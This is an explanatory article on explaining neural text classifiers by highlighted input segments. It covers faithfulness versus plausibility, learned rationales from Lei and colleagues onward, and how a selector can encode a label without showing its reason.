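# Explaining neural text predictions by parts of the input, and what such explanations leave hidden

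## What it means to explain a prediction by parts of the input

In natural language processing (NLP), researchers often explain a neural network's prediction about a text by pointing to some of the words in that text. If a network labels a film review negative, the explanation might be the words "badly paced". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sorted the field's explanations into ten kinds, including training examples that influenced the prediction and explanations written as sentences. They put highlighted words at the least abstract end of their scale, because a highlight can only refer to particular words in the given text. They also named accountability as perhaps the main reason for wanting explanations, because somebody has to find out why a network made a harmful mistake.

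### Text classifiers

A text classifier maps a text to a set of numbers, one for each class. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or word pieces) and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network computes a number for each class from the sequence of vectors, and a last step, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The prediction score is the probability or other number that a network gives to an output.

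Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labeled by sentiment. Their hypothetical classifier correctly labels "we never feel anything for these characters" as negative, with a score of 0.95. It gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only 0.18 for negative and 0.82 for positive, the only other class, so it gets this review wrong. An explanation has to cover the wrong prediction as well as the correct one.

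Between the tokens and the scores, different networks do different things. A recurrent network takes the tokens one at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state. In the simple version that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe, the update at step t is

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector of the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step, U and W are learned weight matrices, and g is a simple non-linear function. The network uses the same U and W at every step. After the fifth token of the "handsome" review, h₅ depends on all five words, and a classifier can compute its scores as softmax(V h₅), where V is a third weight matrix.

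Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. It keeps one vector per token, rather than a single state passed along the sentence, and updates all the vectors together in each layer. An operation called attention computes how much each token should take from the vectors of other tokens, then mixes them in those proportions. The word "unfulfilling" can therefore affect the vector for "drama" directly, without passing through "suspense".

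### Masks, rationales and two ways to judge them

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, that selects part of a text. For "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", the mask 1 0 0 0 0 selects "handsome" and 0 1 1 0 0 selects "but unfulfilling". Any such selection, from one token to several sentences, is an input segment. A segment offered as the explanation of a prediction is called a rationale, or highlight. Some methods instead give every token an importance score, usually shown as a heat map. Keeping only the tokens that score above some threshold turns the scores into a mask.

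A post hoc explanation is computed for a network that was trained without any part that produces explanations. The alternative is to build such a part into the network from the start. Madsen and colleagues point out that post hoc methods cannot harm a network's accuracy, since they don't change the network, but that critics doubt they can give true explanations of a network that wasn't designed to be explained. Building the explanation in does not guarantee that it is true either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a network that has to be checked like any other.

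Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the network's prediction. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In the misjudged review, suppose a method explains the positive prediction by highlighting "handsome", which looks sensible. If the network instead relied on "drama", perhaps because the training data held many well-liked dramas, that explanation is unfaithful. Highlighting "drama" would have been better, even though it looks odd. Nobody can tell from the review alone which word the network relied on.

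For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human opinion kept out of any test of faithfulness. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the network would already understand the network and not need the explanation. They also reject better human performance as evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is random. They warn of a judge who relies on a convincing but false account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

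### From human marks to learned rationales

The word "rationale" first referred to text that people marked to help train a classifier, not to an explanation of a classifier's prediction. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that people who label a text also mark the phrases that support the label, so that classifiers could learn from fewer examples. One of the authors did this for 1,800 film reviews and marked between eight and nine phrases per review on average. In a timing study with four annotators, three took roughly twice as long to choose the label and mark phrases as to choose the label alone.

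The classifier was a support vector machine, which in this case gave each word a weight and added the weights up; it was not a neural network. From each review x the researchers made several contrast documents v, each with one marked phrase deleted. They then trained the classifier to be surer of the original than of the contrast. For a positive review, with w standing for the word weights, the extra condition is

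w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where μ is the required margin. Training may break the condition at a cost. With the largest training set, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

In that study, Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on cut-down reviews. Removing the marked phrases hurt accuracy, but keeping only those phrases hurt it more, so the marks covered much of the useful evidence but not all of it. In four cases, two annotators marked some of the same words, one to support a positive label and the other to support a negative one. One of these passages begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". In these cases at least, the highlighting did not show the annotators' reasoning. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later treated the marking itself as a random process in which an annotator who knows how to classify correctly chooses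 what to highlight.

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, brought human rationales to neural networks. Their network computes a vector for each sentence of a document. Trained on rationales marked by people, it also estimates the probability that the sentence is a rationale for a positive label and the probability that it is one for a negative label. It multiplies each sentence vector by the larger of the two probabilities, adds up the results, and classifies the document from the sum. On film reviews it reached 90.4% accuracy, against 87.1% for the same kind of network with an unweighted sum and 86.7% for one that learned its sentence weights from the document labels alone. It also outperformed every other method tested on four further tasks, which involved judging the reliability of published clinical trials,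 though by margins of about 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points.

This network can explain a prediction by printing the sentences with the highest weights next to it. These may not be the sentences that influenced the result most, although Zhang and colleagues hold that they are, by construction. A sentence's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight, so a heavily weighted sentence can still count for little if the final layer makes little use of its vector. The trial reports also had about 300 sentences each, so many small contributions could add up.

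Researchers still use human marks, or rationales, as training data. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) tests them with transformers that read pathology reports and name the site of the primary cancer. It finds that adding rationales can lead a network to attend more to similar passages in new reports. It also warns of a sampling bias, since the reports with rationales had failed an initial quality check.

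Marks of this kind take work to make, and for many tasks nobody has made any. Zhang and colleagues credit Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) with an earlier way of generating rationales automatically. Later neural methods build on *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which trains a network to select a short piece of text that is enough for the prediction, without any marked examples. This also changed the meaning of "rationale". Zaidan and colleagues used the word for something a person supplied to record why they chose a label, whereas Lei and colleagues use it for something a network produces, which people take as the reason for the network's output. Comparing the two kinds of rationale shows whether the network's selections look right to people, which is plausibility, but doesn't test faithfulness.

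### Three questions about a segment

Saying that some words "explain" a prediction can mean at least three things, and the methods differ in which of them they test.

A segment is sufficient for a prediction if the network, given only that segment, produces a score close to its score for the whole text. Lei and colleagues train for this property.

We can test whether a segment matters to a prediction by deleting, masking or replacing its words, leaving the rest of the text in place, and seeing whether the prediction changes. Such a deliberate change is called a perturbation. Removing the whole rationale measures its comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction weakens without it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) used perturbations to find which input words go with which output words in networks that output text, such as translations.

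A score trajectory shows where in the text the network's score rises. It is the sequence of scores the network produces when given the first word, then the first two words, then the first three, and so on. Gupta and Schütze (2018) applied this idea to recurrent networks and looked for where the score peaks.

The answers can differ for the same text, so a reader needs to know which question a highlight answers in order to interpret it. Suppose a review reads "superb acting, superb script", and "superb acting" alone is enough for a confident positive score. Deleting it may barely change the score, because "superb script" is still there. A segment can therefore be sufficient without being necessary. In "not bad", a network that handles negation will probably raise its positive score when it reads "bad". Yet "bad" on its own would get a low positive score, and deleting it would leave only "not".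 The rise marks where the evidence became complete, and that evidence includes the earlier word "not".

### Internal computation and the claim to be tested

We can answer all three questions by giving a finished network texts and reading its scores, without examining how it computes them. The network's internal computation consists of the intermediate quantities it computes and the steps that turn them into its output. For the recurrent network above, these are the hidden states h₁ to h₅ and the operations that lead from each to the next and from the last one to the scores. Each hidden state contains 200 numbers, so a five-word review produces a thousand numbers in the hidden states alone.

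Printing the thousand numbers would describe the computation completely but wouldn't help anyone understand it. A useful statement about internal computation has to mention hidden quantities and what they do. For example, a certain number in the hidden state might go up at the word "but", and later steps might then give more weight to what follows. "The score drops if you delete *but*" is a different kind of statement, because it relates a change in the text to a change in the output and mentions nothing in between. The distinction is less clear when one network selects a rationale and a second network predicts from it, because the mask is an intermediate quantity for the pair but part of the input for the second network. The term "reasoning" is even vaguer than "internal computation". Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a network's reasoning process is and how two of them could be compared, and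 they found no standard definition in use.

In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) write that because these methods explain predictions by input segments, they "do not shed much light on the internal computations" of the network. The remark comes in a short section near the end on explaining individual predictions. The section first mentions human rationales, loosely citing both Zaidan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for the idea of asking a model to generate explanations along with its prediction, although the 2007 classifier of Zaidan and colleagues returned only a label. It then describes three works that use parts of the input: Lei and colleagues on learned rationales, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola on perturbation, and Gupta and Schütze on peaks in the prediction score.

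The sentence covers only those three works, and "much" makes its judgement a matter of degree. The three methods could still be useful for other purposes. The survey discusses deleting words in a later section, together with deleting hidden units, and discusses heat maps under visualization, so the judgement as written applies to neither. But the only reason Belinkov and Glass give for it, that the explanation consists of input segments, would apply equally to deleted words.

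## Learned rationales: selecting text that is enough for the prediction

Lei and colleagues train two networks together. The selector, which they call the "generator", reads the whole text and produces a mask that selects some of the tokens. The predictor, which they call the "encoder", computes the score from only those tokens. The selector learns from the texts' ordinary labels alone. If it leaves out the informative words, the predictor gets the score wrong, and training adjusts both networks.

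Their main test uses reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and add an overall rating. Lei and colleagues rescale the ratings from 0–5 stars to 0–1. For a review with five stars for appearance, they want the selector to pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

### The predictor and the selector

The predictor is a recurrent network that processes the selected words. A last step turns its final hidden state into a predicted rating ỹ between 0 and 1. The squared error is (ỹ − y)², where y is the reviewer's rating. When the network predicts ratings for several aspects at once, the squared errors are added up.

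The error compares the prediction from the selected text with the reviewer's rating. Lei and colleagues describe a rationale as text that leads to nearly the same prediction as the full input, but training doesn't use a prediction from the full input. The selector therefore learns to find text that is sufficient to predict the rating. The rationale can explain only the prediction that the predictor makes from it.

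The selector runs one recurrent network from left to right and another from right to left, so at each token it has a summary of the words on both sides. From these it computes a probability of selecting that token, then draws a zero or a one. In the simpler version the draws are independent:

p(z|x) = p(z₁|x) · p(z₂|x) · … · p(zₗ|x)

Here x is the text, z is the mask and l is the number of tokens. If three tokens have selection probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mask 1 1 0 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Each probability depends on the whole text, but the draws are independent, which makes them hard to coordinate. In "superb acting, superb script", one "superb" may be enough. If the selector gives each a probability of one half, it will pick both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time.

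In the dependent version, the selector goes through the text in order, and each probability also depends on the choices already made:

p(z|x) = ∏ₜ p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

A small extra recurrent layer records the selector's earlier choices. After selecting the first "superb", the selector can lower the probability of selecting the second, or raise the probability of selecting "acting" to complete a phrase.

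### Short selections in few pieces

With the squared error alone, the selector could simply keep everything. Lei and colleagues add a penalty on the mask:

Ω(z) = λ₁ · (number of selected tokens) + λ₂ · (number of breaks)

A break is a place where the mask changes between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The total loss for a mask is its squared error plus Ω(z).

Suppose a ten-word review reads "the beer pours a deep ruby red but tastes flat" and has an appearance rating of 0.9, with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02. The phrase "a deep ruby red" has four words and two breaks, so its penalty is 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.08. The four scattered words "beer", "deep", "red" and "tastes" have eight breaks, so their penalty is 4 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.20. Suppose also that the predictor gives 0.8 for the phrase, 0.9 for both the scattered words and the full review, and 0.5 when it receives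 nothing.

| Selection | Length penalty | Break penalty | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a deep ruby red" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| four scattered words | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| all ten words | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The phrase is chosen even though its prediction is slightly worse. The scattered words would be chosen only if their squared error were more than 0.12 lower than the phrase's. Even if their prediction were perfect, the phrase's prediction would have to be off by more than about 0.35 for them to be chosen.

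The weights in the example are much larger than the real ones. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice that. At λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty is 0.0024 for the phrase and 0.0060 for the scattered words. The errors were also small. The best network that read full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087.

The penalty makes selections easier to read, but their shape then partly reflects what the researchers wanted them to look like. For example, training with the penalty can lead a network to use a phrase even if it would predict best from four separate words.

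### Training through a random choice

Because the selector draws its masks at random, training minimizes the expected cost, which is the average over all masks, weighted by their probabilities:

E[cost] = Σ_z p(z|x) · cost(z)

A ten-word text has 1,024 possible masks. The average beer review, at about 145 words, has more than 10⁴³, too many for any computer to sum over. Lei and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the expected training objective from sampled masks. The gradient is the rate at which this expected value changes with each network weight, and training moves the weights in small steps in the opposite direction.

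The predictor's part is easy. Draw a mask, compute the gradient of the squared error in the usual way, and average over a few draws. This doesn't work for the selector, because once a mask has been drawn, a tiny change in the selector's weights leaves its zeros and ones as they were. What the change does affect is how probable each mask is. Writing θ for the selector's weights:

∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ_z cost(z) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ

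The cost stays outside the derivative because, for a fixed mask, it doesn't depend on θ. But this is no longer an average, since the terms have lost their probability weights, and so it can't be estimated by drawing masks from the selector. To restore the weights, multiply and divide each term by p(z|x), and use the fact that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p:

∂E[cost]/∂θ = Σ_z p(z|x) · cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ = E[cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ]

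Now a few sampled masks are enough for an estimate. Researchers know this method as REINFORCE, the name that Williams gave it in 1992.

An example with one word shows why this gradient estimate works and why it is noisy. Suppose the selector computes a number a for the word and selects it with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), currently 0.5. The derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to a is 0.5 if the draw selects the word and −0.5 if it doesn't. Each draw contributes this derivative multiplied by the training loss. If the loss is 0.09 with the word and 0.16 without it, the contributions are 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 and 0.16 × (−0.5) = −0.08. Their average is −0.0175, so a step against the gradient raises a and makes the useful word more likely to be selected. But half of all draws contribute 0.045, which lowers a. The noise is much worse with 145 words, because they all share one loss.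 Lei and colleagues mention known techniques for reducing this noise as a possible improvement.

### The beer reviews

Julian McAuley and colleagues, who compiled the beer data, had labeled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspect or aspects it describes. Lei and colleagues used these reviews as a test set. Precision here is the percentage of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect.

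They compared their selectors with two baselines. One was a support vector machine that scores single words and pairs of words. The other was an attention network whose most heavily weighted words served as its rationale. All methods selected about the same amount of text, 13 or 14% for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
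| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent selector | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Dependent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The dependent selector performed best in every comparison, but only slightly better than the independent one. Both had low precision at first and selected the right sentences after several passes through the training data.

This kind of precision is a lenient measure. Even the word "the" counts as correct for smell if it is in a sentence about smell, so 95.1% precision doesn't mean that 95.1% of the selected words are relevant to the rating. Precision also compares the selected words with human labels, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

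The result also depends on the choice of training data. Beers that smell good tend to taste good, and the average correlation between two ratings was 63.5%. A network could therefore predict the smell rating quite well from a sentence about palate. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts one aspect's rating from the other four, and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect where its error was largest. They dropped taste from the test because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50% after this step.

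Later work has often used the original, correlated reviews, on which the same basic design does far worse. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) list a precision of 32.4% for appearance when a recurrent version keeps 10% of the text. The correlations may not account for the whole gap, because their setting also differs in other ways, such as reducing the ratings to positive and negative. Still, the earlier 96.3% was measured on data from which researchers had removed much of the correlation that can lead a model to pick the wrong sentence.

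### Finding similar questions

Lei and colleagues also used the method to find earlier questions that resemble a new one on AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. The predictor turns each question into a vector, and training brings the vectors of similar questions closer together than those of unrelated ones. The data contain 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had marked as similar. For each test question, the network ranks 20 candidates.

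The measure is mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions rank nearer the top. On the test set it was 53.0% with the full body of each question and 60.0% with the titles, which people write as summaries. The dependent selector reached 54.6% with 11.6% of the words and 55.6% with 32.8%. The independent selector reached 53.6% with 9.7% of the words but 52.6% with 19.7%, just below the score with the full body.

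Question bodies contain a lot of irrelevant detail, which may be why leaving out most of the text helped a little. Some selected passages were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but identify a problem well. Nobody had labeled the right passages in these questions, so Lei and colleagues judged the selections by performance on the retrieval task. A selection can be useful for retrieval even if no reader would see it as a reason.

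### Masks that a gradient can pass through

REINFORCE is noisy because the training signal stops at the zeros and ones. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced each random zero or one with a random number that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between.

Their distribution, HardKuma, starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. For each token, the selector outputs two positive numbers a and b that set the shape. Then a mask value comes about in three steps:

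k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first step turns a uniform random number u into a draw from a Kumaraswamy distribution. The second stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1 (these limits are adjustable). The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, u = 0.1 gives a mask value of exactly 0, u = 0.5 gives about 0.58, and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. With these values of a and b, about 16% of draws are 0, about 21% are 1, and the rest lie between.

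All the randomness is now in u, which does not depend on the network's weights. For a given u, the mask value changes smoothly with a and b except where the last step cuts it off, so the error can pass back from the predictor to the selector. The formula also gives the probability that a mask value is 0. Bastings and colleagues can therefore compute the expected number of selected words exactly and steer training towards a chosen percentage, whereas Lei and colleagues had to try out values of λ₁.

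On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. A reimplementation of the original sampling method, selecting the same amount of text, reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%. These scores are close to the method's published numbers, so HardKuma's gain of nearly ten points on palate is probably real. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma classified 45.8% correctly while selecting about 40% of the words. The sampling method classified 42.2% correctly, and a network that read every word classified 47.4% correctly.

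Other methods keep the mask strictly binary. One popular method computes the prediction with zeros and ones but computes the gradient as if they were the smooth values behind them. SPECTRA, a component of *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), uses no random draws. It finds the best-scoring mask within a fixed budget. A 30% budget, for example, allows at most three tokens out of ten.

### Training the two parts separately

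Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, gave up joint training. Their method, FRESH, has three stages. First, an ordinary classifier, the support model, learns to predict the label from the full text. Next, a method such as attention or gradients scores how important each token is to that classifier, and a simple rule selects either the k highest-scoring tokens or the k consecutive tokens with the highest total score. Finally, a new predictor learns the task from the selected snippets alone.

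The scores do not have to be faithful to the support model. If they are poor, the snippets will be less informative and the final predictor less accurate, but the snippets will still be its only input. The drawback is that FRESH explains only the final predictor, not the support model, which processed the full text and may have worked quite differently.

Jain and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks. All the networks were based on BERT (a transformer already trained on a large body of text) or its close relatives. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification quality from 0 to 1, for the best variant of each method. The percentages are the maximum share of the text that each rationale could contain.

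| Task | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH's scores also varied much less between training runs. On the single sentences, five runs of the original method that differed only in their random starting point scored between 0.47 and 0.84, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The comparison puts the older methods at some disadvantage. Both tended to select everything or nothing, and Jain and colleagues cut their selections to the fixed length before classifying. They also didn't search for good settings for the HardKuma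 method, and they suspect that blanking out words inside a transformer may harm it.

In a further test, people replaced the predictor and judged 100 film reviews from the rationales alone. They got 92% right with unbroken stretches chosen by FRESH, 88% with those from the original method, and 84% with random stretches of the same length. People can apparently judge a film review from almost any third of it, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that a method found the most important part.

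### What the training objective rewards

Later papers restate the training objective in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another. For a label Y and a rationale Z,

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the rationale. If positive and negative labels are equally common, H(Y) is one bit. If a segment reveals the correct label 90% of the time for both classes, H(Y|Z) is about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

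*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) gives maximizing this quantity as the conventional way to choose a rationale, with a selector and a predictor as the two players in a cooperative game. The connection with training goes through cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, which is the average of −log of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. Its expected value is

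H(Y|Z) + (a term that measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones)

The extra term is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect predictor. As Chang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), a flexible, well-trained predictor therefore brings the cross-entropy down to H(Y|Z). The selector can then reduce it further only by choosing a Z with a lower H(Y|Z), within the limits on length and breaks. Since the data fix H(Y), lowering H(Y|Z) is the same as raising the mutual information between Y and Z. This argument applies to classifiers but not to the original beer experiment, which used squared error. In that case, the remaining loss is the variance of the rating given the rationale.

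On this reading, the objective contains texts and labels but no existing network to explain. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) say explicitly in *Breaking Free from MMI* that the game explains the connection between a text and its label, not the output of a particular model. Critics also object that the objective can favor segments that merely correlate with the label, and that it offers little reward for finding the rest of a rationale once most of it has been selected.

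### Selectors built on pretrained transformers

One might expect that replacing small recurrent networks with BERT would improve the rationales. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite on the correlated beer reviews. For smell, the basic design scored an F1 of 41.8 against words marked by people when it used a one-layer recurrent network, and 44.9 with three layers. With BERT it scored 32.0. (This F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the marked words that the selector found.)

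They attribute the problem to how a transformer mixes information between tokens. After many layers, the vectors of different tokens in a text become similar, which makes it harder for the selector to tell useful words from the rest. They measured how much the vectors within a text vary in BERT and two related models, and found far less variation in the last layer than in the others.

Their remedy is to split one pretrained model, using the first seven layers of the 12-layer BERT as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. The last two selector layers each discard some tokens, and an extra training term compares predictions from the rationale with predictions from the full text. When it kept 10% of the words, this model reached F1 scores of 56.8 for appearance, 64.0 for smell and 50.2 for palate. The best earlier BERT-based method in their comparison reached 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1,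 and the basic design reached 25.2, 32.0 and 29.7.

The basic design with BERT still predicted appearance with 91.5% accuracy in that comparison. It could find enough text to predict the label, but people had marked different text. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, argue that human marks are the wrong standard. If biased training data lead a network to predict cancer from a hospital's name, they want the rationale to show that name. They instead judge selectors by accuracy at a fixed length.

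By that standard, large pretrained models do very well on simple tasks. A selector and predictor based on BERT averaged 91.2% accuracy over ten runs using about 10% of the tokens in each film review, against 91.4% for BERT on the full text. The reviews had at most 256 tokens, so about 25 tokens were enough. A smaller version of BERT lost slightly more accuracy, falling from 88.9% to 88.1%. Dai and Goebel then trained the smaller pair to imitate the larger pair's selections and predictions as well as learning from the labels. This raised its accuracy to 90.6%, above the small model's accuracy on the full text. The larger model's rationales evidently contained patterns that the smaller one hadn't learned from the labels alone.

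*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) departs furthest from the original design. It uses a single transformer that classifies the full text and, in the same pass, outputs a mask for every class. During training, Brinner and Zarrieß blend the unselected tokens towards a neutral filler, feed the result back into the same model, and reward masks that preserve the correct prediction. They also blend out the selected tokens instead, and reward masks that weaken the correct prediction. They use these altered texts to train only the masks, and train the classification on full texts. On film reviews the classifier scored 0.975, slightly above an ordinary classifier at 0.965 and well above their version of the two-network design at 0.930. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) applies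 a related idea to an already trained classifier, by searching for a mask for each text.

### What the design guarantees

In the original design, the predictor received only the selected tokens, so whatever it used to compute the score must have been in the rationale. Liu and colleagues call this "certification of exclusion". Suppose the selector keeps "a deep ruby red" from the ten-word review, and somebody changes "flat" to "crisp". If the selector still keeps the same four words, the score will be the same, however complicated the predictor is. A heat map for a network that processes the whole text doesn't guarantee this because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the vector at one word of a recurrent network or transformer may contain information from any other word.

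The guarantee holds only if the selector picks the same four words. The selector also takes "flat" as input, so changing that word may change the mask. Unselected words can therefore affect the score through the selection, and a selector can even encode the answer in its choice of tokens, a failure known as degeneration. The guarantee covers only the predictor, not the two networks together.

It also guarantees more about the words left out than about the words kept. Dai and Goebel go too far when they write that the selected features are the ones the prediction actually uses. The predictor might respond only to "ruby" and ignore the other three words, and the highlight would look the same.

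How well the guarantee holds depends on the implementation. Bastings and colleagues, like Dai and Goebel, replace unselected words with zero vectors rather than removing them, so the predictor can also use the positions of the selected words. In HardKuma, a selected word may have a mask value of 0.58 or 0.05, a difference that a plain highlight doesn't show. Yuan and colleagues write that their predictor uses only the rationale after training, but their selector layers apply the mask to vectors that already contain information from neighboring tokens. If the predictor takes those vectors as input, information about the discarded words may reach it. The model by Brinner and Zarrieß processes the whole text before it classifies, so its masks have no such guarantee and need testing like any other explanation.

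Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee, even where it holds in full, doesn't explain why the selector chose a particular rationale or how the predictor gets from the rationale to its answer. A standard BERT predictor still passes the selected words through twelve transformer layers before producing a score.

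## How a selector can pass on an answer without showing its reason

A selector reads the whole text, so it can compute the label before it selects anything. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case with two labels, 0 and 1. The selector picks the first word of a text if the label is 0 and the last word if the label is 1. The predictor can then get every label right from the word's position alone. For example, if 1 stands for a good appearance rating, the review "the beer pours a deep ruby red but tastes flat" gets a 1, and its rationale is "flat", which describes the beer's taste.

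This rationale could hardly be shorter, and it is sufficient, since the predictor gets the right label from it. But it explains nothing, because "flat" has no bearing on how the beer looks. Yu and colleagues call this failure degeneration. The predictor is still guaranteed to have used nothing outside the rationale, but the selector had already worked out the label from the text, and the rationale shows only the result.

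*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a more general version. If the full input determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as classes, a selector can encode any label by selecting at most one feature, whose value the predictor can ignore. For example, with four classes and a four-word text, selecting the first word could stand for the first class, selecting the second word for the second class, and so on. If training also penalizes longer selections, such a code becomes the preferred solution, so the length penalty that Lei and colleagues added to keep rationales readable also favors codes.

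Training may not find a code even when one exists. Yu and colleagues looked for one by training the original design on sentences about a beer's appearance, penalizing it for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three pieces. The selector mostly picked color words. From a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it took only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these descriptions begin with the color, so the selector could have used some colors to signal a good rating and others a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% with the full text. Yu and colleagues call the color words a clue, which seems right, since some drinkers may mark a beer down for being yellow.

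### A third player for the unselected words

The rationale "flat" leaves out all the useful words. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network, the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the text with the rationale blanked out. They train the selector to keep the original predictor's error low and the complement predictor's error high. In the example, the complement predictor easily predicts the label from "the beer pours a deep ruby red but tastes", which raises the selector's loss.

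Write X for the text, R for the rationale, Rᶜ for the rest of the text and Y for the label. Yu and colleagues want three conditions to hold:

- Sufficiency: p(Y|R) = p(Y|X)
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y|Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y|R) + h
- Compactness: at most s selected words and at most c breaks

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, and h is a margin that the researchers choose. The selector minimizes

L + λ · max(0, L − Lᶜ + h) + (penalties for exceeding s and c)

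where L is the predictor's cross-entropy, Lᶜ is the third player's, and λ is a weight. Suppose the two labels are equally common and h is 0.5 bits. With the first-or-last-word code, both networks predict perfectly, so the middle term is 0.5λ. If the rationale contains all the evidence and the rest contains none, L is 0, Lᶜ is one bit, and the middle term vanishes.

They prove, term by term, that a selection rule meeting all three conditions is a global minimum of this loss. Predictors that are flexible enough bring L down to H(Y|R) and Lᶜ down to H(Y|Rᶜ). Since R comes from X, H(Y|R) can't be lower than H(Y|X), and the two are equal exactly when R is sufficient. Each of the other terms is zero exactly when its condition holds. A rule that meets all three conditions therefore minimizes every term.

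The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists. If the evidence fills a third of a review and the limit is a tenth, there may be none. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum. The conditions concern only how much information the rationale and the rest of the text contain about the label, not the form it takes, so a rationale that contains all the evidence plus a code can also meet them.

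Yu and colleagues tested the game on beer reviews with a good or bad appearance rating. They also tried an "introspective" selector, which receives both the text and the label that a separate classifier predicts from the full text. They hoped this would improve accuracy but expected it to make degeneration worse. The table shows accuracy and precision when the selectors keep 10% of the words, and recall at 20%. With the full text, accuracy was 87.59%.

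| Method | Accuracy (10%) | Precision (10%) | Recall (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.70 | 17.75 | 19.84 |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05 | 86.14 | 79.98 |
| The same with the third player | 83.45 | 86.54 | 85.16 |
| Introspective selector | 87.10 | 68.37 | 59.63 |
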